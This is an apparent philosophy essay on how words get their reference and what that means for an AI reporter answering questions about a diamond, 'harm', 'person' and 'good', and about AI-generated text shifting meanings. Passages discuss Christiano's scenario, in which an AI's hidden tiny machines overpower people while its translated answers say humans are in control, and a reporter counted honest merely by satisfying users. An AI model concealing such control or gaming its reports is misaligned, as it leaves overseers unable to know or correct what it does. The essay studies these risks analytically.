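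A reporter can often give a useful answer without settling the dispute. Suppose someone asks whether race affected who got mortgages in a city, and lenders there turned people down because of the race they took them to be. The reporter should describe how the lenders classified people and what they did as a result. To do that, it needs a variable for the lenders' beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. A reporter that looked only for a biological division would badly mislead the questioner by answering "no", and so might one that had concluded that "race" refers to nothing.

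### Good on two planets

In 1988 Richard Boyd proposed that moral words refer in roughly the same way as natural-kind words. On his account, a moral word refers to the natural property that causally regulates people's use of it. A property regulates a word's use when causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. For "good", Boyd suggested a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. If he is right, people can discover what goodness is and correct their mistakes about it, as they did with water.

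Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a moral version of Putnam's story. In the simple form given in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), what regulates the word "right" on Earth is whether an act maximises happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, people are much like us and use "right" to guide praise and blame as we do, but a different property regulates the word. Suppose that it is whether an act respects certain duties. A visitor from Earth says that it is right to break a promise to a dying man because more people will be happy as a result, and her host says that it is not right. The argument runs:

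1. If causal regulation fixes reference, "right" refers to maximising happiness on Earth and to respecting duties on Moral Twin Earth.
2. So the visitor and her host can both be speaking the truth, and they don't contradict each other.
3. But they do seem to disagree about what is right.
4. So causal regulation does not fix what "right" refers to.

Travellers who learned the chemistry would decide that "water" means something different on each planet, and they would have nothing left to dispute. But learning which property regulates each community's use of "right" would not settle whether to break the promise. Horgan and Timmons use the case to support noncognitivism, the view that moral judgements don't describe the world in the way factual beliefs do.

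According to Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (2018), defenders of Boyd's kind of view usually either try to explain away the intuition that the two communities disagree or revise their account of what moral language means. For example, one could say that the visitor and her host want incompatible things done, so they conflict even if their sentences don't. David Copp tried several ways to avoid the argument, but Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, answered that his attempts only made the difficulties plainer. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) holds that Horgan and Timmons's argument is mistaken, though it agrees that a certain kind of definition of moral words cannot be given. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, also thinks the argument fails, but finds other serious problems in Boyd's theory.

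Väyrynen replies that the objection never applied to Boyd's theory, because the theory puts an epistemic constraint on reference. "Good" refers to a property only if the causes of people's moral judgements make those judgements roughly true of that property over time, so a critic can't simply stipulate that a different property regulates the word on each planet. This is a good defence of Boyd, but it makes his theory harder to apply. To find what "good" refers to, a translator would have to know which causes of people's moral views lead them towards the truth and which, such as propaganda, lead them away.

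A recent version of the problem doesn't depend on what the words refer to. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers someone who knows everything about what is right, both in our sense and in the twin community's, but still has to decide which sense to consult when acting. A very knowledgeable AI would be in the same position. If it answered Earth's users by one property and the twins' users by the other, it would be treating "right" as it should treat "water". But a user who heard both answers would still want to know what to do. The AI would serve her better by reporting that breaking the promise would make more people happy and would also betray a dying man's trust.

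### Harm, chimpanzees and tiny machines

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a drug trial harmed anyone. Past uses of "harm" trace back to broken bones, stolen savings and ruined reputations, which share no physical structure. Several properties fit nearly all of these cases, including being left worse off and having one's rights violated. Only the second fits a volunteer whom the doctors deceived about the drug and who recovered because of it. Answering just "no" would hide the deception, and answering just "yes" would suggest that the drug made her ill. The reporter should explain that the volunteer recovered and that the doctors lied to her.

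Arbital uses the question "Is a chimpanzee truly a person?" to show how a change in world model can raise a question of value. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how to value a mind that has only some of them. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no recursive language (the ability to build sentences inside sentences). Arbital supposes that everyone knows these facts, so the remaining question is how much to care about chimpanzees. If developers redefined "person" as a list of brain regions and abilities, they would settle that question without anyone having discussed it.

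The steps used to find diamond would not avoid this problem, because people still have to choose which features to explain. If developers chose conversation, the AI would find the mechanisms behind language and exclude chimpanzees, but it would probably include them if developers chose the capacity to suffer. Choosing hardness and brilliance for diamond was far less contentious.

In 2021 Christiano described a case with much higher stakes. An AI plans to build tiny machines that people have no concept of. When it translates the result into the human model of the world, the translation leaves out the machines, and people appear to be in control. In fact, the machines could easily overpower people, and computers made of such machines are steering the future. If people ask "Are we in control?", the translated answer may be "yes". They may also get the wrong answer if they ask whether they are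 free to think things through as they want, because the machines could be manipulating their thinking.

Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, then came to think it was probably manageable. He gave several reasons:

- People don't need to understand everything now. If they stay safe and go on thinking well, they will eventually learn about the machines, and can leave it to their future selves to judge whether they were really in control.
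- To corrupt people's thinking, the machines must have effects that people can describe. Suppose that they slightly bias apparently random events in people's brains, so that people end up choosing to make more paperclips. An AI that knows about the bias can report it, even if nobody understands how the machines produce it.
- If the AI is causing trouble with the machines, or could prevent it, then it must be reasoning in some way about their long-term effects. People need honest answers from that reasoning, and it concerns outcomes they already understand.
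- If computers built from the machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either simulate them or understand why they will have those effects, and people could have that knowledge translated.

Christiano called this view tentative, and it assumes that people can otherwise keep up with their AI. Under that assumption, he has a good answer to the worry that people lack the concept of a tiny machine, but his argument doesn't settle what "in control" means. One natural test is whether the outcome would change if people decided differently, which an AI could check by changing the decision in its model. But if the machines shape the decisions themselves, people could pass this test and still have lost control. The AI would also have to work out what people would have decided without interference, which requires distinguishing interference from ordinary influence, such as a friend's advice, that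 also changes what happens in someone's brain. Christiano's first reason, leaving the judgement to people's future selves, works only if nothing has corrupted them in the meantime.

### When a word's history is a good guide

A translator can decide how far to rely on a word's causal history by asking two questions:

1. Does one underlying property explain the features that people notice in the samples?
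2. Would speakers defer to the discovery of that property, even where it contradicts their own judgements about what the word applies to?

In Putnam's example, Archimedes might have refused to defer, replying that a metal's odd behaviour didn't matter because anything with gold's usual properties was gold, but Putnam was confident that he would not. An AI that predicts how people would react to such a discovery should model their reaction to accurate evidence, because a clever enough speech might get people to accept almost any definition.

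| Word | Does one property explain the samples? | Would speakers defer to it? | What the reporter should consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Yes | Yes | The crystal structure |
| Recession | Roughly | Mostly | What economists find |
| Depression | Perhaps not | Yes | The symptoms and whatever sustains them |
| Pencil | No | No | Form, purpose and makers' intentions |
| Money | Only a rule that people accept | No | The rule, and whether the item satisfies it |
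| Good | Disputed | Disputed | The facts that bear on the decision |

Shoppers would ignore an economist who announced that ten-dollar bills had never been money. With "good", Boyd could point out that people have changed their moral views after learning new facts. But if someone told them which property had regulated their use of the word all along, many would still ask whether things with that property were really good.

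The word "person" shows why a translator needs to ask both questions. Nearly everyone people have called a person was human, and human biology explains why they walk upright, talk and form friendships. A translator that asked only about a shared property would conclude that "person" means a member of our species. But if an intelligent alien landed and began to talk, few people would accept a DNA test as proof that it was not a person.

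## Words whose examples come from AI outputs

AI systems now supply part of the history of how words are used. People read AI-written descriptions of diamonds and look at AI-made pictures of them, and later AIs learn from both. If a word refers to what its uses trace back to, enough of this material might change what it refers to without anyone intending it, as happened with "Madagascar".

### A blue chick and a technique that doesn't exist

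In 2023 a picture of a "baby peacock" with bright blue feathers spread across social media. Snopes found the picture in Adobe's stock library, which labelled it as AI-generated. Real peacock chicks are mottled brown. According to British Birds' *AI-generated images and their impact on birding* (2024), a similar picture, with the bird sitting in someone's palm, drew thousands of admiring comments.

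The pictures also reached search engines. PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren't Happy* (2024) describes a user's screenshot of 15 Google results for "baby peacock", of which only four were real photographs. When PetaPixel repeated the search, several AI images came up, though some were now in articles debunking them. IFLScience also found an AI image among Bing's first results.

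One screenshot is weak evidence of how far the pictures spread. Nothing suggests that "baby peacock" now refers to something else, and there are no blue chicks for it to refer to. People who believed the pictures were wrong about what peacock chicks look like.

"Vegetative electron microscopy" has a better-documented history, although it names no technique. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper and commented on it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, suggested that it came from a two-column article published in 1959. The word "vegetative" is directly across from "electron microscopy" in that article, so a computer that read straight across the page would join them.

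Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to faulty scans of two papers from the 1950s. They also found it in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

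Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since replaced. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Nobody knows how many of them got it from a language model, and the papers from 2017 and 2019 predate GPT-3.

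On a causal theory, the phrase has different referents in different papers. Authors who used a scanning electron microscope and mistranslated its name were probably referring to scanning electron microscopy, and one publisher corrected the phrase to that. But if an author took the phrase from text that goes back to the bad scan, its causal history leads only to two expressions that nobody had meant to combine. A language model may have learned from both kinds of text.

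### Whether reference survives a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the words in AI outputs may refer to things, which helps to know before asking whether those outputs can change a word's referent. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence to a friend. Luke's use of the name traces back to Peano through other speakers, so he has said something false about Peano, even if all he knows about him comes from one mistaken sentence in an article. The ants' trail has no such connection, so they have said nothing. A language model trained on the same article has a connection like Luke's. Critics object that such a model receives only strings of symbols, but those strings have histories, and speakers can refer to things without knowing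 the history of their words.

Kripke requires a borrower to intend to keep the word's reference, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have even the unreflective sort of intention that a child has. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber where a screen of text is his only connection to the world. If he learned to converse normally, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano.

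In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replied that history alone doesn't determine what a word refers to. History can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ, because there was no XYZ around when people on Earth used the word. But it can't explain why the word refers to H2O and not oxygen, since every sample of water also contains oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't help much, because their use varies. A chemist who asks for a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, but in an isotope-sensitive experiment she may mean something purer.

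Ostertag's objection is a form of the qua problem, and it counts just as much against purely historical theories of human reference. Hybrid theories can answer it by adding a modest description, such as "drinkable liquid", which rules out oxygen. A model that borrows the word "water" also doesn't have to solve the problem again. If earlier speakers made the word refer to H2O, the model only needs to inherit that referent. The intention to borrow is therefore the more serious obstacle. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

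Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further. When a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. If she means the animal and the object turns out to be a cricket bat, she has said something false, even if her listeners naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every word needs an intention like this to be meaningful, and that language models have none. Training teaches them to predict pieces of text, so any intentions they had would be about text.

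One of their supporting arguments is weak. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning is intended. That is true when the word enters the model, but later layers adjust the numbers to fit the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT in which an ambiguous word's encodings clustered by sense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts could end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, so they conclude that a model's outputs don't respond to what the texts mean. An externalist can accept this, because the identical networks on Earth and Twin Earth also have the same weights, yet their words refer to different liquids.

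On their view, readers give AI outputs a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Even if this is right, a reader who picks up a word from an AI may then use it intending to refer to something. AI outputs could therefore affect what people's words refer to without referring to anything themselves.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a middle position. He thinks a historical chain can connect a model's word to a thing but doesn't explain how the model uses the word appropriately, for example by distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas. He explains this with referential profiles, which are structured sets of descriptions, inferences, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes through which people converge on the same thing. On his account, training turns the traces of these profiles in human writing into numerical structure, which may give models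 a derivative kind of reference.

Rhee also discusses a stricter proposal by Coelho Mollo and Millière, under which an internal state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so. Both proposals give a translator more to check than a word's ancestry. "Vegetative electron microscopy" has ancestors but hardly any profile, because nobody can explain how to perform it or how it differs from other techniques.

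### What an AI's "high risk" label refers to

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that philosophers have built too many human peculiarities into their theories of reference. They invent SmartCredit, a neural network that labels a mortgage applicant called Lucie "high risk". SmartCredit never took part in a baptism and has no intention to borrow anyone's word. Cappelen and Dever propose that training serves as the grounding instead. Programmers label old cases by hand, and a scoring rule rewards the network for matching them. On this view, the network's label refers to the property for which the programmers labelled the cases.

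They admit that this leaves choices open. Suppose a programmer, Pat, wrongly marks three reliable borrowers as high risk. The label might refer to being high risk, or to being either high risk or one of those three people, which is the disjunction problem again. Pat's mistakes become part of the label's meaning if it refers to whatever the marked cases in fact share, but not if it refers to the property Pat had in mind.

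The best reading of a network's label can also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a borrower is high risk, and the network lowers its estimate of the probability of high risk from 1% to 0.1%. The penalty rises by less than 2% under one common rule, the Brier score, and by 50% under another, log loss. Cappelen and Dever describe a network that makes very confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. The best reading of its label might be "high risk" under the Brier score and "bitcoin speculator, or high risk" under log loss.

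They choose the reading that would give the system's users the most knowledge. This is sensible for a bank that wants useful software, but dangerous as a test of honesty, because it favours readings that make the AI's outputs true. A reporter that regularly mistook glass for diamond might then count as reliably reporting "diamond or glass".

For names, Cappelen and Dever adapt Evans's idea of a dominant source. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote the principle, a system can refer to an object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a model had learned mostly about one famous Muhammad, a boxer, it would be referring to the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. Their objection assumes that a model lumps together everything it learned under one spelling, which the BERT study gives some reason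 to doubt. But it shows that the principle needs a way to decide which information belongs together.

### Slow switching

Suppose someone moves a woman to Twin Earth in her sleep. On her first morning she points at a glass of XYZ and says "That's water", which is false because her word still refers to H2O. After she has drunk, washed in and talked about XYZ every day for years, most externalists would say that her word now refers to XYZ, even though she has noticed no change. Philosophers call this slow switching, and the best-known discussions are by Tyler Burge and Paul Boghossian.

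Burge used such cases to ask how people can know their own thoughts if the contents of those thoughts depend on their surroundings. He argued that they still can, because whatever fixes the content of a woman's thought about water also fixes the content of her thought that she is thinking it. Boghossian pointed out that the switch could still make her reasoning invalid. In his example, a man once met Pavarotti swimming in a lake on Earth. After the switch, he hears Twin Earth's Pavarotti sing and concludes that the singer he heard once swam in that lake. Both premises seem true to him, but "Pavarotti" refers to a different man in each.

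The same could happen to a reader who combines old books with new AI reports. Suppose the reader reads in an old book that diamonds scratch sapphire, and in an AI report that the vault contains a diamond. The reader can infer that the stone in the vault would scratch sapphire, but only if "diamond" has the same referent in both. An AI trained on both kinds of text could make this mistake on a large scale.

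The traveller drinks XYZ every day, but someone who only reads about diamonds has no contact with a rival substance. Whether the reader's word would change its referent depends on whether information alone can cause that change, as Evans thought, or whether people must also apply the word to new things, as Devitt thinks.

### A toy model of the shift

Suppose that everything people associate with "diamond" comes, at the start, from people who have handled the stones. Each year 80% of the information survives, and AI outputs replace the rest. After *n* years, the share that comes from people is 0.8ⁿ:

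| Year | Share from people | Share from AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 41% | 59% |

The human share falls below half in the fourth year. It falls more slowly if people supply a fraction *h* of the new information:

share from people after *n* years = *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.8ⁿ.

If *h* were 4/15, the fraction of real photographs in the peacock screenshot, the human share would fall below half in the sixth year. In the long run the share approaches *h*, so it stays above half only if people keep supplying at least half of the new information. Slower forgetting would only delay the drop below half.

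On Evans's account, though, the source of information is where it began, so AI outputs don't become the dominant source just because most information passes through them. An AI that accurately summarises gemmologists' findings passes on information that began with the stones, as a textbook does. If 5% of the information in AI outputs came from something other than diamonds, diamonds would still be the source of at least 95% of what people associated with the word. The referent would shift only if most of the information came from something else, such as moissanite.

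On Devitt's account, text and pictures add no groundings, however many there are. The danger comes when AI outputs change what people do with stones, so a few AI gem scanners in daily use could do more to shift the word "diamond" than a million AI-written articles. Suppose jewellers buy a scanner that labels moissanite "diamond", and they repeat the label to customers while holding out the stone. Each time, they apply the word to moissanite. After enough years, "diamond" might cover both minerals, as "jade" does.

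### When an AI's reports can't be wrong

People might also let an AI decide what a word refers to. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of doing this, using the invented word "gloobish". In semantic deference, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". In metasemantic deference, the word means that feature itself, whatever it is, and the AI is not part of the meaning. A cruder arrangement would make a word apply to whatever the AI applies it to.

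Suppose an AI applies the label "diamond" to a glass copy in the vault. Whether the label is correct depends on how the word gets its referent:

| "Diamond" refers to | The AI mislabels one glass copy | The AI labels all such copies "diamond" |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of stone people named | False | False |
| The feature the AI's label tracks | False | True |
| Whatever the AI labels "diamond" | True | True |

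People who defer to the feature that the AI's label tracks can still catch occasional mistakes, but not consistent ones. If they defer to the label itself, they can't catch any mistakes, so developers could report perfect accuracy, and a reporter that had learned to satisfy its users would count as honest. The owner would be no better off, because she wanted a stone that scratches glass and sells for a high price, and her question would no longer be about whether she has one.

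This is unlikely to happen to "diamond" soon, because people own millions of diamonds and can test them without AI. It is more likely for words such as "high risk" in lending, which people use only because an AI sorts things for them. Deferring to the AI can even be reasonable. Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where lifespans are falling and an AI finds a cause that no language has a word for. People would have to name it by pointing to the cases the AI picked out.

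They could do this safely by applying Putnam's rule for "water" to those cases, because the AI could then still be wrong about some of them.

### A cut-off date and a supply of real stones

One defence is to count only the groundings before a certain date, perhaps the end of 2019. Nothing that happened later could then change the referent, so "diamond" would be protected from every future AI. This defence would also have several drawbacks.

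A cut-off date would block good changes in reference along with bad ones. If the date fell before European mapmakers drew the island, "Madagascar" would still refer to the mainland. Words coined after the date would have no referent. And if "diamond" did come to cover moissanite, a translator that kept to the old referent would mistranslate everyone who had learned the word since. Someone in 2060 who asked for a diamond might mean either mineral.

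Publication dates can also be misleading. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in scanned papers from the 1950s because a computer misread the scans. Retraction Watch notes that a search for the phrase brings up the article from 1959, so a filter based on publication dates would not exclude it. Developers would need to record when each copy was made or altered, as well as when the original was published.

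The other defence is to require continued direct contact with samples. A word would keep its referent as long as people went on applying it to real samples, and AI outputs would count as claims about those samples, not as samples themselves. The referent of "diamond" could then change if people's dealings with stones changed, but not because of a large volume of AI text. Even a few gemmologists could keep the word referring to the mineral if everyone else continued to borrow it from them.

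It is hard to decide what counts as contact. Nobody can have direct contact with Peano any more, and astronomers referred to Neptune before anyone had knowingly seen it. A rule that strictly required direct contact would leave such names without referents, so it should apply only to words for things people can still examine. It is unclear whether seeing a photograph counts. British Birds shows a picture of a black redstart that had been partly hidden by a rock. The photographer used AI software to remove the rock, and the software filled in the hidden part of the bird with the wrong plumage under the tail. A researcher who used the picture as a sample might think she had found an unknown subspecies. The article recommends that photographers declare their edits.

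A robot that sorts stones is in causal contact with them, which makes it harder to decide whether its labels should count as groundings. If they do, its consistent mistakes could change what the word refers to, but if they never do, people may eventually have too few groundings of their own. A workable compromise would be to count a robot's label only when someone has checked the stone, or a random sample of the batch, with an instrument that doesn't rely on the same AI.

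The two defences work better together. A translator could start from the referent the word had at the cut-off date and accept a later change only if people made it through contact with the things themselves. If the old and new referents differed, the reporter would name both and say which one the stone in the vault belonged to.

### Leaving the answer to later theorists

Both defences assume that past events fix what a word refers to now. Temporal externalists hold that later events can also help fix it. The philosopher Mark Wilson imagined islanders who had never seen an aeroplane. If they first saw one in flight, they would call it a "bird", but if they first found one crashed in the jungle, with its crew living inside, they would call it a "house". A temporal externalist can say that whichever word they chose had covered aeroplanes all along. On this view, the decision to accept jadeite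 as jade made it jade even before the decision, whereas LaPorte thinks the word was vague until then.

Cappelen and Dever think something similar is plausible for AI. They describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might become better than doctors at finding cancer, discover a more useful medical category, or drift until it tracked a meaningless mixture of blood measurements. They suspect there may be no answer yet to whether its outputs are still about cancer. The answer could depend on what speakers decide over the next hundred years.

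Iikawa and Sasaki consider the view that later theorists settle what earlier speakers referred to. This seems harmless for gold or water, since people already expect chemists to correct them. But if the theorists are AIs, an AI could help decide whether an earlier AI had told the truth. Suppose a reporter says today that there is a diamond in the vault, but the stone is glass. If AI theorists decided in 2100 that "diamond" covers glass, the report would turn out to have been true when the reporter made it.

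The publisher Elsevier has already tried a small version of this. When Retraction Watch asked about a 2024 paper containing "vegetative electron microscopy", Elsevier replied that the journal's editor took the phrase to mean electron microscopy of vegetative structures. The paper was about cellulose from bacteria, so the new meaning didn't fit. Snoswell and colleagues report that Elsevier later issued a correction.

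Temporal externalists can avoid the worst results by letting later theorists settle only what earlier speakers left open. People today already refuse to call glass "diamond" once they know what it is, so no theorist in 2100 could make the false report true. Theorists could still decide whether a borderline case like lonsdaleite counts as diamond, but an owner who has to choose today whether to call the police can't wait for that decision.
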